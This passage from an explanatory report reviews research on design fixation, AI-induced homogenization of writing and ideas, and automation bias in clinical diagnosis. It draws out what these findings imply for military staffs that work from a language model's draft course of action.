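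### Copying from an example

In chess the blocking idea came from the player, but Jansson and Smith (1991) tested what happens when someone else supplies it. They asked people to design objects such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for the blind and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half received only the written problem, and the other half also saw a picture of an existing solution. The participants were senior mechanical engineering students and, in one experiment, professional engineers, according to *Idea fixation in design*.

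People who saw the picture reproduced its features much more often than people who had not. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that this happened in all four design problems, that experienced designers did it too, and that they copied features even when these were flawed. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. The copying of flawed features is the strongest evidence for it, because a designer who reuses a good feature may simply have recognized a good idea.

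In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test on people who might be expected to resist fixation. The participants were mostly engineering faculty at a workshop on how designers think, and many taught or researched design. They had 45 minutes to invent ways to shell peanuts quickly without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa, and there was a prize for the most solutions.

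Twelve participants also saw an example, a gasoline-powered press that crushed the shells. It was complicated, expensive to build, likely to damage the nuts and unable to separate them from the broken shells. Anyone with an engineering degree could see these problems. These 12 still produced fewer ideas than the 9 people who saw no example, used more of the press's features and put gasoline engines in a larger share of their designs. Because a few of the press's features were sensible, people without the example also thought of some of them, so the evidence for copying is the difference between the groups.

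Unlike the chess players, who seem not to have noticed where their attention was going, the designers who had seen the press agreed afterward that it had influenced them. But they tended to think, wrongly, that it had helped, so asking a staff whether a draft was useful won't reveal whether it narrowed the options.

Another ten participants received the example and a page that broke the task into functions, listed possible energy sources, and offered analogies and a rough calculation. On average, they copied less and had more ideas than people who received only the example. The direct comparisons were not statistically significant at the usual threshold and the groups were small, so the result is only promising. It also doesn't show which part of the page helped.

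### Whether a warning helps

The obvious remedy is to tell people that the example is bad. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) did this with Jansson and Smith's examples. According to Linsey and colleagues, the instructions pointed out the example's shortcomings and told participants not to focus on them, which could cancel the fixation.

A vaguer warning had much less effect. In a study by Ward and co-workers, people asked to avoid solutions similar to the examples produced solutions about as similar to them as people who weren't asked. Those who were asked apparently could not tell which of their ideas came from the examples. A planner told "don't just copy the draft" has the same difficulty, because the draft's northern attack feels like his own conclusion once he has spent a day on it.

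A general caution worked better for Luchins. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of people found the short method when he told them "Don't be blind". That is a large improvement on the usual result, but most attempts to prevent or weaken the set were ineffective, according to an account of his later work on the website of Psychology Software Tools, a vendor of research software. The task may explain part of the difference, because a person who looks again at three jars can soon find A − C and check that it is right, while a designer or planner has no such check.

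A warning that names a specific defect, such as "The draft sends all the fuel over one road," is more useful than "Be critical of the draft." But someone has to find the defect first, and the logistics officer may find it only after the rest of the staff has built three plans around that road. A warning about fuel also gives the staff no reason to question the draft's axis of advance.

### What to expect from a staff that has read a draft

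Suppose a model drafts a COA in which armor crosses in the north, infantry holds in the south, and the attack has three phases with a pause after the crossing. The draft passes the screening criteria, which encourages the staff to treat it as the chess players treated the smothered mate. They have a solution that works and no obvious reason to keep looking.

If the design experiments carry over, a staff that has seen the draft will repeat its features in its own COAs more often than a staff that planned from the order alone. The most telling features are the axis of attack, the location of the main effort and the phasing, because they shape the rest of the plan. The COAs could differ enough to count as distinguishable and still all go north and pause after the crossing. Earlier research cited by Linsey and colleagues found that designers fixate more on common solutions than on unusual ones.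 A draft that looks like a textbook answer may therefore narrow the staff's search more than an eccentric one.

Some of the draft's flaws will probably carry over as well. If the draft pauses the armor where enemy artillery can reach it, planners may include the same pause in COAs they write themselves, even planners who would have criticized it at once in a subordinate's plan. Shared flaws are better evidence of fixation than shared strengths, because two competent staffs might independently choose the north but are less likely to pause in the same exposed place.

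The planners will also sincerely say that they considered alternatives, just as the chess players truthfully reported looking for a shorter win. So a line in the decision briefing saying that the staff examined a southern axis is weak evidence that anyone gave it much attention. Notes on which southern roads and crossing sites the staff studied, and for how long, would be better evidence, closer to what the eye tracker recorded.

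Asking the model for several COAs may not prevent this. In a memory experiment that Bilalić and colleagues describe, people who were given some American states as examples recalled fewer states than people who were given none. Seeing three northern and southern variants on the screen could likewise make it harder for the staff to think of an airborne landing or a plan to bypass the river. Recalling states differs greatly from planning an attack, though, and three distinct COAs from a model might still give the commander more choice than the staff would have produced.

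### Where a staff differs from a chess player

People in these experiments worked alone, while a staff has sections that look at different things. The logistics officer studies fuel and roads whatever the draft proposes, and an intelligence officer who thinks like the enemy has a reason to look at the south. That should help if they begin from different material, but it will help less if they all start by reading the same draft. Working together is not enough on its own, since Linsey and colleagues note that groups generally produce fewer ideas per person than people working alone, even though members feel more productive.

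A staff can also reject a draft outright. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether a plainly bad idea still blocks better ones. When the familiar move was good but inferior, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. In three other positions, where the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from that part of the board.

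This finding is reassuring about terrible drafts, but only if their faults are easy to see. In one position from *Inflexibility of Experts*, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13 percent of Candidate Masters found the best move. Presumably the loss was harder to see than the blunders that Sheridan and Reingold used. Together, the results suggest that absurd drafts are less dangerous than mediocre ones, or than drafts whose faults appear only several steps into a war game, which the staff may skip.

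Time is another difference. The chess players stopped searching after a few seconds, although they could have gone on. A staff has hours or days, receives new reports and must explain its choice to a commander who can send it back to work. It is unknown whether the longer search frees the staff's attention or only produces a more detailed northern plan. Nathan Crilly, who studies fixation at Cambridge, says in the Department of Engineering's *Thinking inside the box* that little is known about how fixation occurs in professional projects with conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams. Military staffs work under similar conditions.

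Finally, a staff can't look up the best plan the way one can look up the best move in a chess problem. The peanut experiment measured how many ideas participants produced and how many features they copied, but fewer ideas need not mean a worse final design. A commander wants two or three sound COAs, so a staff that thinks of five concepts instead of nine is worse off only if the commander would have chosen one of the four it missed.

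Examples can also help. A novice staff that doesn't know how to cross a river is better off with a mediocre draft than with none, and even an expert's familiar solution is usually a good place to start. The kind of example probably matters. In the peanut experiment, the complete machine narrowed people's ideas, but the group that also had a list of energy sources used the widest range of sources. COA-GPT's closest equivalent is the list of six forms of maneuver in its prompt, which goes to the model but not to the staff officer, who sees only the finished plan. The designers in these studies copied from human work, but researchers have since found fixation on AI-generated images and text too.

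## How AI drafts narrow people's ideas and writing

The engineers who saw a peanut press copied parts of it, and individual readers of a language model's draft tend to do something similar. Language models can also make a whole group's work more alike, because people who ask a model similar questions get similar answers. This can happen even if each piece is better than what its author would have produced alone.

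Researchers measure pull by comparing people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't, and convergence by comparing finished pieces with one another. Most of the experiments used short tasks and paid online participants, so their results are better evidence of how people in general use suggestions than of how staff officers do.

### Suggestions that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to join an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. With some participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and with others that it is bad.

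People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side it favored. Few simply pasted in its text; on average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without its help and accepted only 11.5 percent whole. The effect was about half as large for people who took four to six minutes as for those who finished in under 160 seconds, so haste explains only part of the effect.

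The assistant also changed what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Most did not notice the slant. Even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent called its suggestions unbalanced.

The researchers deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided, so the experiment shows the effect a slanted tool can have but doesn't measure how slanted ordinary tools are. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) did not instruct their model to be one-sided. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, plus an email asking their boss for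 leave. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

Indian and American texts became more alike when the writers had AI suggestions. A program that guessed the author's country was right for 90.6 percent of texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of texts written with it. For the emails requesting leave, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent.

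Indian writers mostly kept their own subjects. Christmas was the favorite festival of 3 out of 24 writers without AI suggestions and 5 out of 36 with them. Their descriptions changed more. Without AI, people wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali or cooking biryani in the Malabar style, while texts written with AI tended toward family gatherings and rich spices. A planning staff might likewise keep its own idea of attacking from the south but use the model's stock phases and timings. Anyone who checked only the axis of attack would then think the staff had developed the whole COA independently.

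The suggestions also saved time, which is a strong reason to accept them. Indian participants finished 35 percent faster with them, and Americans 30 percent faster.

### Fixation with an image generator

An image generator returns a finished picture, which is closer to a complete COA than autocomplete suggestions of a few words at a time. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues gave 60 people with some experience in visual design 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot. All 60 saw the same example, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty could use the image generator Midjourney, 20 could use Google's image search and 20 had neither.

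The fixation score is the share of the example's features that a sketch repeats, so a sketch with 7 of the 14 scores 0.5. Scores were higher in the Midjourney group than in the group without a tool, and the statistical analysis left almost no doubt about the direction of the difference. But image search raised scores nearly as much, and the uncertainty ranges for the two tools overlap heavily. The experiment is good evidence that looking at more pictures didn't make people copy the example less, but it doesn't do much to show that AI pictures increase copying more than other pictures do.

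Midjourney users also had somewhat less original ideas. They probably drew fewer sketches too, but the evidence is weak, and the difference disappears when the analysis accounts for time spent using the tool.

The generator made people copy an example it had not produced. From interviews and session records, the researchers suggest that people fixated both while writing prompts and while drawing from the results. Presumably a prompt that borrows from the example produces more pictures like it. Some people also shifted their fixation from the example to the AI's images. An officer who types the staff's first idea into a prompt may likewise get it back in a more finished form, as with COA-GPT's multiple bridges.

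### Better ideas that resemble one another

In the best-known experiment on convergence, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some story writers plot ideas from generative AI. According to the summary in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were more similar to one another than the stories of unaided writers. No single writer could have noticed this loss of variety, because it appears only when the stories are compared.

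Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found the same trade-off in 2025, when they reanalyzed experiments by Lee and Chung. According to *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to creative tasks with or without ChatGPT. Outside raters judged one idea from each person and scored the ChatGPT users' ideas higher. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that in the reanalysis, 94 percent of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with other ideas, and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today reports that every idea from the human-only group was unique.

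The toy task is the most striking case, but HR Dive reports that sets of ideas were consistently narrower with ChatGPT across five experiments. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both now old. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still far less varied than people's. These results left open whether later models would close the gap.

Convergence can also occur when people don't copy a text. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games. The feedback improved their play, but players across the platform converged on similar opening moves. War is more like chess than story writing in this respect, because an opponent can prepare for a popular opening.

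### How researchers score variety

A person can count distinct ideas, but has to decide when two ideas are the same. Researchers often let software do the comparison. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual measure of how close two lists are is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first list × length of second list)

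A list's "length" here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Suppose three plans have the two-number lists (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5), all of length 5. The similarity of the first two is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25 = 0.96. The similarity is 0.60 for the first and third, and 0.80 for the second and third. The mean pairwise similarity is (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or about 0.79, and subtracting this from 1 gives a diversity score of 0.21. If the staff replaces the third plan with a copy of the first, the diversity score falls to about 0.03.

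Real embeddings are much longer. Agarwal and colleagues used lists of 3,072 numbers. They found that the mean similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when writers had AI suggestions.

The score has a weakness when used to compare plans. Two orders that differ only in the words "north" and "south" describe very different attacks, but an embedding model may well score them as near-duplicates. It may also score two descriptions of the same plan as different because one is terse and the other wordy.

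### Whether models give everyone the same answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of score to 25 language models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had a mean similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore add less variety than expected.

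For comparison, they report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline is too low, because random pairs mostly answer different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

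The objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In the original study, pairs of responses to the same request still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. They point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive without human answers for comparison.

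Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, did have human answers. They compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with unaided people on short stories, advertising slogans and new uses for common objects. Their measure divides the models' diversity by the people's:

human-relative diversity = (1 − mean similarity of the model's answers) ÷ (1 − mean similarity of people's answers)

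If people's answers to a task have a mean similarity of 0.6 and the model's have 0.7, the ratio is (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. A ratio of 1 or more means that the model's answers are at least as varied as people's. With ordinary prompts, all three models fell below 1 on all three kinds of task. This also held when the researchers compared plots, slogan templates and underlying uses instead of whole-text embeddings, which partly addresses the concern that the score only measures style.

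The gap between models and people had not closed by early 2026, at least for these models. But Azad and Baten sampled the models working alone. People who receive a model's answer can change it, and a military staff would.

### What people do with the draft

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of dividing work between a person and a model. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed creative hypotheses, such as explanations for why the stars were vanishing one by one. Unaided people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the model, a version of Qwen3, all involved dark matter.

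When people edited the model's draft into a final answer, their answers varied more than if everyone had copied the model, but less than unaided answers. Raters scored the edited answers higher on average than unaided ones, and people spent less time on them. When people wrote the draft and the model finished it, the answers were even better, but this saved little time and also reduced variety.

But when the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, their hypotheses were more varied than those of unaided people, and their stories were only slightly less varied. This fits the peanut experiment, in which people who also received a page of hints seemed to copy less. A model that gives a staff six ideas to explore may do less harm than one that gives it a finished COA.

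Variety also depends on how many people use the model. Let x be the share who do. If H is the diversity among unaided answers, A the diversity among aided answers and B the average difference between an unaided answer and an aided one, then

diversity of the whole group = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

The formula adds up the three kinds of pair that can be drawn from the group. If H = 0.50, A = 0.30 and B = 0.60, diversity is 0.50 when no one uses the model, about 0.53 when a quarter of the group does, 0.50 again at half, and 0.30 when everyone does. Diversity rises at first because a few aided answers add something the unaided group lacked, then falls because the aided answers resemble one another.

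These values are invented, but several of the curves in the study peaked at partial use. The researchers simulated these curves by mixing answers from separate groups, so they don't show what happens when colleagues talk. If the result carries over to military planning, a staff could consider a wider range of options when one planner works from a model's draft than when nobody does, but the range would narrow if every section started from that draft.

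### Getting variety back

In Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke and Terwiesch recommend three easy ways to counter this narrowing of ideas: varying the prompt, breaking the task into steps and trying several models. Meincke adds that starting with human ideas may help.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of the advice on models. They replaced a single model with a pool of five from different families and told the models to write as different personas. In most settings, people who worked with this mixture produced more varied answers than those who worked with the single model. This is more encouraging than the warning from Jiang and colleagues, but the experiment changed the models and the personas together, so it can't show which helped. Azad and Baten also moved models closer to human variety by giving them personas and by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of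 words more random.

Rewording the prompt has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues added phrases that, for instance, asked for an original metaphor or told the model to avoid the answer most models would give. Embedding scores rose clearly across 15 models. Under the strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more answers became impossible to classify. The researchers didn't check the quality of the answers.

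A planner who asks for "three creative COAs" may therefore get three that sound less alike but still cross the river in the same place. Asking separately for a northern crossing, a southern crossing and a plan that avoids the river would produce COAs that differ in substance, but the planner would have to think of those options first.

### A better plan from a narrower set

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that generative AI can improve people's creative work and may make up for weaker creative ability. It also finds that people who work with AI produce more similar results in some settings. The results on creativity differ much more between studies than chance would explain, so there is no reason to expect the same gain every time a model is added. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, average quality rose most, and variety fell most, when people simply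 copied the model's answer.

Whether a model's draft helps a commander depends on what the staff would have written without it. Suppose a war game could score COAs out of 10, and an unaided staff would produce a 4, a 6 and a 9. With a model's draft, it produces a 7, a 7 and an 8. The average COA has improved, but the commander chooses only one, and the best available has dropped from 9 to 8. If the unaided staff would have produced a 4, a 5 and a 6, the draft has improved both the average and the best COA. A tired or inexperienced staff is more likely to produce weak COAs like these without a draft. A draft is also more likely to help a staff that would skip the war game, because that staff would never find out which COA was the 9.

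Similar COAs also tend to fail together. Three good northern attacks are all useless if the enemy has moved its reserve north. None of these experiments involved a military plan, so they don't show whether models' COAs are this similar. But a headquarters that rates each COA separately could see its ratings steadily improve without noticing that it had stopped considering attacks in the south.

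## How AI suggestions sway clinical diagnosis

Diagnosis is the best-measured case of professionals making a judgment after a machine has proposed an answer. Most participants in the diagnosis experiments were doctors doing familiar work, and the researchers usually knew the correct diagnosis, so they could tell good advice from bad.

Even without AI, a doctor's first diagnosis affects what they find out next. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how experienced clinicians store diseases as "illness scripts", which link the people at risk, the disease process and its usual signs. A doctor who suspects that a patient's chest pain is acid reflux asks about meals and antacids, but may not ask about last week's long flight or order the scan that would show a clot in the lung. Because nobody checked for a clot, the record then contains several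 findings that fit reflux and none that fit a clot.

The next doctor reads "reflux" at the top of that record and continues the treatment. After three handovers, the guess looks like an established fact. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum. Something similar could happen in a headquarters if a draft puts the enemy's reserve in the north. Reconnaissance units would go north to confirm it, and the next shift would inherit a map full of reports from the north. The experiments on AI advice cover only the start of this process, because the clinicians judged cases but didn't hand them on to anyone else.

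### Pathologists with an AI's figure on the screen

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells. Over half of the experts had more than 15 years of experience. Pathologists make this estimate routinely, because some genetic tests are unreliable if a sample contains too few tumor cells. Counting every cell takes too long, so they estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

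In the first stage, the experts judged 20 images unaided. Two weeks later, when they had presumably forgotten most of their earlier figures, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's percentage on the screen and marks on the cells it had detected. In each stage, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The AI was a working detection program, very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the others. In the second stage, the experts could see the AI's answer while forming their own, like a military staff that opens a draft before starting work.

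The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts the second estimate from the other two figures. Apart from a constant and an adjustment for each participant, it came out as

AI-assisted estimate = 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure

A coefficient of 0.44 means that if a pathologist gave two images the same unaided estimate, but the AI's estimate was 10 points higher for one, the pathologist's assisted estimate for that image was on average 4.4 points higher. The coefficients for the unaided estimate (0.55) and the AI's estimate (0.44) add up to almost 1, so the assisted estimate is close to a weighted average of the two, and 0.44 is roughly the average weight of advice. A pathologist who said 20 percent unaided and then saw the AI's 40 percent would give an assisted estimate near 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6 percent.

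The 0.44 coefficient probably overstates the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without AI, and pathologists who return to an image after two weeks often give a different figure. Suppose the true figure is 40 percent, the pathologist first estimates 20, and the AI gives 40. A second look without the AI might produce 32. The equation would attribute some of that change to the AI because its figure lies in the same direction. In the extreme case, where a pathologist's two errors are unrelated and the first is typically about as large as the AI's, both coefficients would be near 0.5 even if the pathologist never saw the AI's figure. In practice, the two errors are partly related, since someone who overcounts large cells will probably do it again. Some of the 0.44 is therefore likely to be real influence, but measuring how much would have required a control group.

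Rosbach and colleagues treat the positive coefficient as evidence of anchoring, but a fairly accurate AI deserves some weight.

They also found that the AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the unaided estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently discounted worse advice but did not ignore it. The missing control group matters here too, because an unusually poor first estimate makes the AI's advice more likely to count as better, and a second look would tend to correct such an estimate anyway. Giving worse advice a weight of 0.30 can reduce the error or increase it. If the truth is 25, moving 30 percent of the way from an unaided estimate of 20 to an AI figure of 35 gives 24.5, which is nearly right, but moving 30 percent of the way from 30 to 40 gives 33, which increases the error.

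The experts were more accurate on average with the AI. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25 percent tumor cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell above or below that threshold. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert had crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, correctly in 29 cases and incorrectly in 38. A military staff's estimates could likewise become more accurate on average while more of them end up on the wrong side of a feasibility limit.

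The 38 wrong changes make up 7 percent of all assisted estimates, which is the study's rate of automation bias. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. But some experts whose first estimate was close to the 25 percent line would have crossed it without any AI.

Under time pressure, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the coefficient of the experts' own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Part of this shift could have occurred because hurried first estimates were less accurate and so predicted the second ones less well. Experts made 19 wrong changes with the time limit and 19 without it. The hurried ones were further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4, though 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference. Laboratory studies of anchoring found no confirmed effect of time, so these results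 are modest evidence that haste matters more when the anchor is advice.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Participants who felt more confident with the AI on the screen relied on it more. Confidence also rose overall when the AI was present, so a staff's confidence in a plan based on a model's draft is a poor indicator of whether the staff has checked it.

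### Deliberately wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, chose at random which physicians received bad advice, so their comparison doesn't depend on an earlier estimate. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with access to suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. They could consult the suggestions at any point, whereas some trials fix whether the clinician or the AI goes first. Half the physicians were offered the model's suggestions unchanged, and the rest were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

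Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered advice and 73.3 percent with the planted errors. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. Half of the second group's cases contained no planted error, so the drop in the altered cases was probably larger than the difference between these averages. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

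The trial showed that a course on evaluating AI output was not enough to protect these physicians from bad advice. Sánchez points out that the result doesn't show the training was useless, because every participant had received it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

Older evidence suggests that experience protects better, at least partly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI's suggestion, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

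In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on brain scans with and without AI. The right-hand columns of the table show how often readers rated scans as unremarkable with and without the AI, for scans on which it had raised a false alarm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable with a false AI alarm |
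|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. It is uncertain how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. The aneurysm study did include readings without AI, and false alarms had no visible effect on its most experienced readers, but each group supplied only 30 ratings.

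An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years of experience. The readers judged mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which were published in July 2026. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. Their eyes paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time. These differences look too small to explain the whole drop.

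The same readers did better with the AI even when it raised false alarms. They correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy mammograms it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 percent without it. Readers can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but nothing prompts them to check a spot the AI failed to mark. If this carries over to planning, a staff may catch a bad crossing site in a draft more easily than it notices that the draft omits the ford in the south.

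Incorrect advice also sways physicians when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Trials in which AI helped, or made no difference

The largest trials of AI in diagnosis had good results. Sánchez reports on a Swedish screening trial that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists in 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support.

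AI can narrow a radiologist's attention and still improve the diagnosis. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. According to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*, radiologists with the AI looked at less of the breast, 9.5 percent of its area instead of 11.1, and spent longer on the lesions. The chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 0.93 to 0.97. So a military staff that looks at less of the map after reading an AI's draft plan isn't necessarily planning worse. It depends on how often the draft directs the staff to the right place.

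Results with language models are more mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and another group only the usual sources. Sánchez reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions they disagreed with, but the trial didn't test either explanation. If they did dismiss correct suggestions, they were anchored on their own first impressions, and more trust in the model would have helped.

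The form of the advice can matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as five ranked diagnoses with short reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The step-by-step version improved their accuracy most, even though it offered only one diagnosis and the researchers had not removed the model's mistakes. Presumably the radiologists could see where the reasoning departed from the image. This gives planners reason to doubt that a list of three COAs is automatically safer than one COA with its reasoning shown.

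Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more with images than with written cases because its suggestions about images are easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, military courses of action are poorly suited to AI help, because checking one properly means war-gaming it.

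### How far a staff resembles a clinician

Pathologists can count the cells in an image and calculate how far off an estimate was, but nobody can do this for a plan. The commander carries out only one COA, and its result depends partly on luck and on what the enemy does, so the staff can't compare it with the results of the COAs it rejected. This should strengthen anchoring in staffs. A blood test may contradict a wrong diagnosis the next morning, but a staff may not find out that a plan is mediocre until the war game, or until the battle if it skips the war game. The difference is smaller for the parts of a plan that somebody can check. Once an engineer has calculated that a bridge can't carry tanks, the draft's claim that it can should lose most of its influence.

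The lack of a right answer in military planning also makes it harder to say when deference to AI is a mistake. An August 2026 *JAMA* essay, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people working with AI. Researchers can test that claim case by case in medicine. Plans have no comparable score, so a staff that follows an AI draft closely might be anchored, or it might be right to trust a better planner.

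Feedback should matter for a similar reason. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and many of them will have learned from biopsies and later scans whether their judgments were right. Medical feedback is patchy, particularly for tumor percentages, which pathologists seldom check by counting, but wartime planners usually get even less. If experience protects people because it brings feedback, staff officers should be more easily swayed by an AI draft than equally experienced radiologists are by an AI suggestion. They would also find it hard to learn how far to trust the model, because ten drafts that read well are much weaker evidence of its reliability than the ten correct suggestions the radiologists saw.

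Most of these clinicians judged alone, as the chess players did. A military staff has separate sections, which should weaken anchoring if some of them do their own analysis before they see the draft. Clinicians do not always work alone, though. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes care as the work of teams, and two radiologists usually read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The second reading helps because the two readers can make different mistakes. If all of a staff's sections start from the same draft, planners could mistake their early agreement for independent confirmation.

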